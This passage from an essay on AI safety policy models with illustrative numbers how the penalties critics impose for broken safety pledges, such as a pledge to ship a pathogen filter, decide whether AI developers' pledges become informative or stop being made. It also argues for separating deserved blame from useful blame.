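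The finding suggests that fear of such accusations can discourage true claims as well as empty boasts. Presumably these firms worried that advertising a good record in one area would invite people to compare it with everything else they did. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Carlos and Lewis warn policymakers and activists that monitoring companies too aggressively could stifle the practices they want to encourage.

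A firm that hides a certificate is still better than an indifferent one, because it has done the work to earn it. But if a developer tests its models carefully and tells nobody, its rivals can't copy the method and legislators can't cite the tests as proof that such testing is affordable. A developer that gets no credit for its tests may also drop them when money is short.

### A model of pledges and penalties

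A simple model shows how criticism can make pledges trustworthy or stop developers from making them at all. Suppose a developer can pledge to put the pathogen filter on every model, and that pledging brings it trust, recruits and goodwill worth 10. A careful developer breaks the pledge with probability 0.4, because even well-meaning developers sometimes give in to pressure, and a careless one breaks it with probability 0.8. A developer that breaks its pledge suffers an extra penalty, *k*, on top of anything it would have suffered for the missing filter anyway. A developer that doesn't pledge gets neither the credit nor the extra penalty.

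Pledging is worthwhile if the credit exceeds the expected penalty, which is 0.4*k* for the careful developer and 0.8*k* for the careless one.

| Penalty *k* | Careful developer: expected penalty | Careful developer: net gain | Careless developer: expected penalty | Careless developer: net gain | Who pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | Both |
| 15 | 6 | 4 | 12 | −2 | Only the careful one |
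| 30 | 12 | −2 | 24 | −14 | Neither |

When the penalty is 5, every developer pledges, so outsiders learn nothing from a pledge. When it is 15, only careful developers pledge, and a researcher choosing an employer can rely on the pledge as a sign of care, though even these developers will fall short two times in five. When it is 30, nobody pledges, and outsiders again cannot tell the two kinds of developer apart. Pledges separate them only if the penalty is between 12.5 (10 ÷ 0.8) and 25 (10 ÷ 0.4). The hiring game of Jeffers and Schaefer had no such upper limit, because its honest applicants never fell short.

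The numbers are invented. In practice, the penalty comes from the separate reactions of journalists, customers, employees and courts, and it applies only when somebody discovers the shortfall. If outsiders discover half of all shortfalls, a penalty of 15 becomes an expected penalty of 7.5, so the careless developer pledges too.

The credit also would not stay at 10 if careless developers pledged freely, because people would trust pledges less. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and the credit is 10 times the share of pledging developers that are careful. With a penalty of 10, a careless developer expects to lose 8 by pledging, so careless developers will keep pledging until the credit falls to 8, which happens when a quarter of them have pledged. The change from worthless pledges to informative ones is therefore more gradual than the table suggests.

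A more serious omission is that pledging doesn't change anyone's conduct in the model, although the case for aspirational talk is that it can. Suppose the careful developer's staff try harder because of the pledge, which cuts the chance of a shortfall from 0.4 to 0.3. With a penalty of 30, its expected penalty falls from 12 to 9, so it now pledges, provided the extra effort costs less than 1. The model also leaves out everyone who relies on the pledge. A hospital that stops taking its own precautions because of the pledge could end up worse off than if the developer had made no pledge.

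Silence also carries no penalty in the model, but critics can change that by criticising developers that pledge nothing. If a silent developer loses 5 as a result, a pledge is worth 15 more than silence. The careful developer will then pledge even when the penalty is 30, because it expects to lose only 12, while the careless one still won't. With a penalty of 15, both will now pledge, because the careless developer expects to lose 12. The range of penalties for which pledges are informative rises to between 18.75 and 37.5.

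People who criticize developers severely for breaking safety pledges should therefore also criticize those that make none. *The MisAnthropic Statement* named only the developer with the strongest reputation for safety. If critics usually did this, other developers would have a reason to avoid acquiring such a reputation. The signatories can reduce this risk by being just as ready to name a developer that commits to nothing.

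### Deserved blame and useful blame

This arithmetic doesn't measure how much blame a developer deserves. If a penalty of 30 would frighten every developer into silence, critics have a reason to hold back, but a developer that lied is no less guilty. The most useful penalty could also be harsher than a careful developer deserves, as with the penalty in the hiring game.

In ordinary life, people easily distinguish how much someone is at fault from how to respond. A teacher may go easy on a pupil who volunteers a careless answer, even though she still thinks it was careless, because she doesn't want the rest of the class to stop volunteering. Similarly, someone can believe that a developer was badly at fault for breaking a pledge and still choose a response that leaves other developers willing to make one.

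The distinction also lets us answer La Rochefoucauld and Hobbes together. A developer that professes safety without meaning it may be guiltier than an indifferent one and still be better for everyone else. Whether it is better for them depends mostly on whether people check what it says. If they do, employees and legislators can use its words against it. If they don't, its words may mainly make everyone worry less than they should.

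Critics can often respect both considerations by being more lenient with developers that admit their shortfalls. Suppose the penalty for a shortfall is 5 if the developer reports it and 30 if someone else finds it first. Reporting then carries the lower expected penalty whenever outsiders would have found the shortfall more than one time in six. The difference is also roughly fair, since reporting ends the deception. The drawback is that careless developers will pledge too, since they expect to lose only 4 if they report every shortfall. Outsiders will then be unable to tell from the pledge who is careful, but they will eventually be able to tell from the reports, because over ten models the careless developer will report about eight missing filters and the careful one about four.
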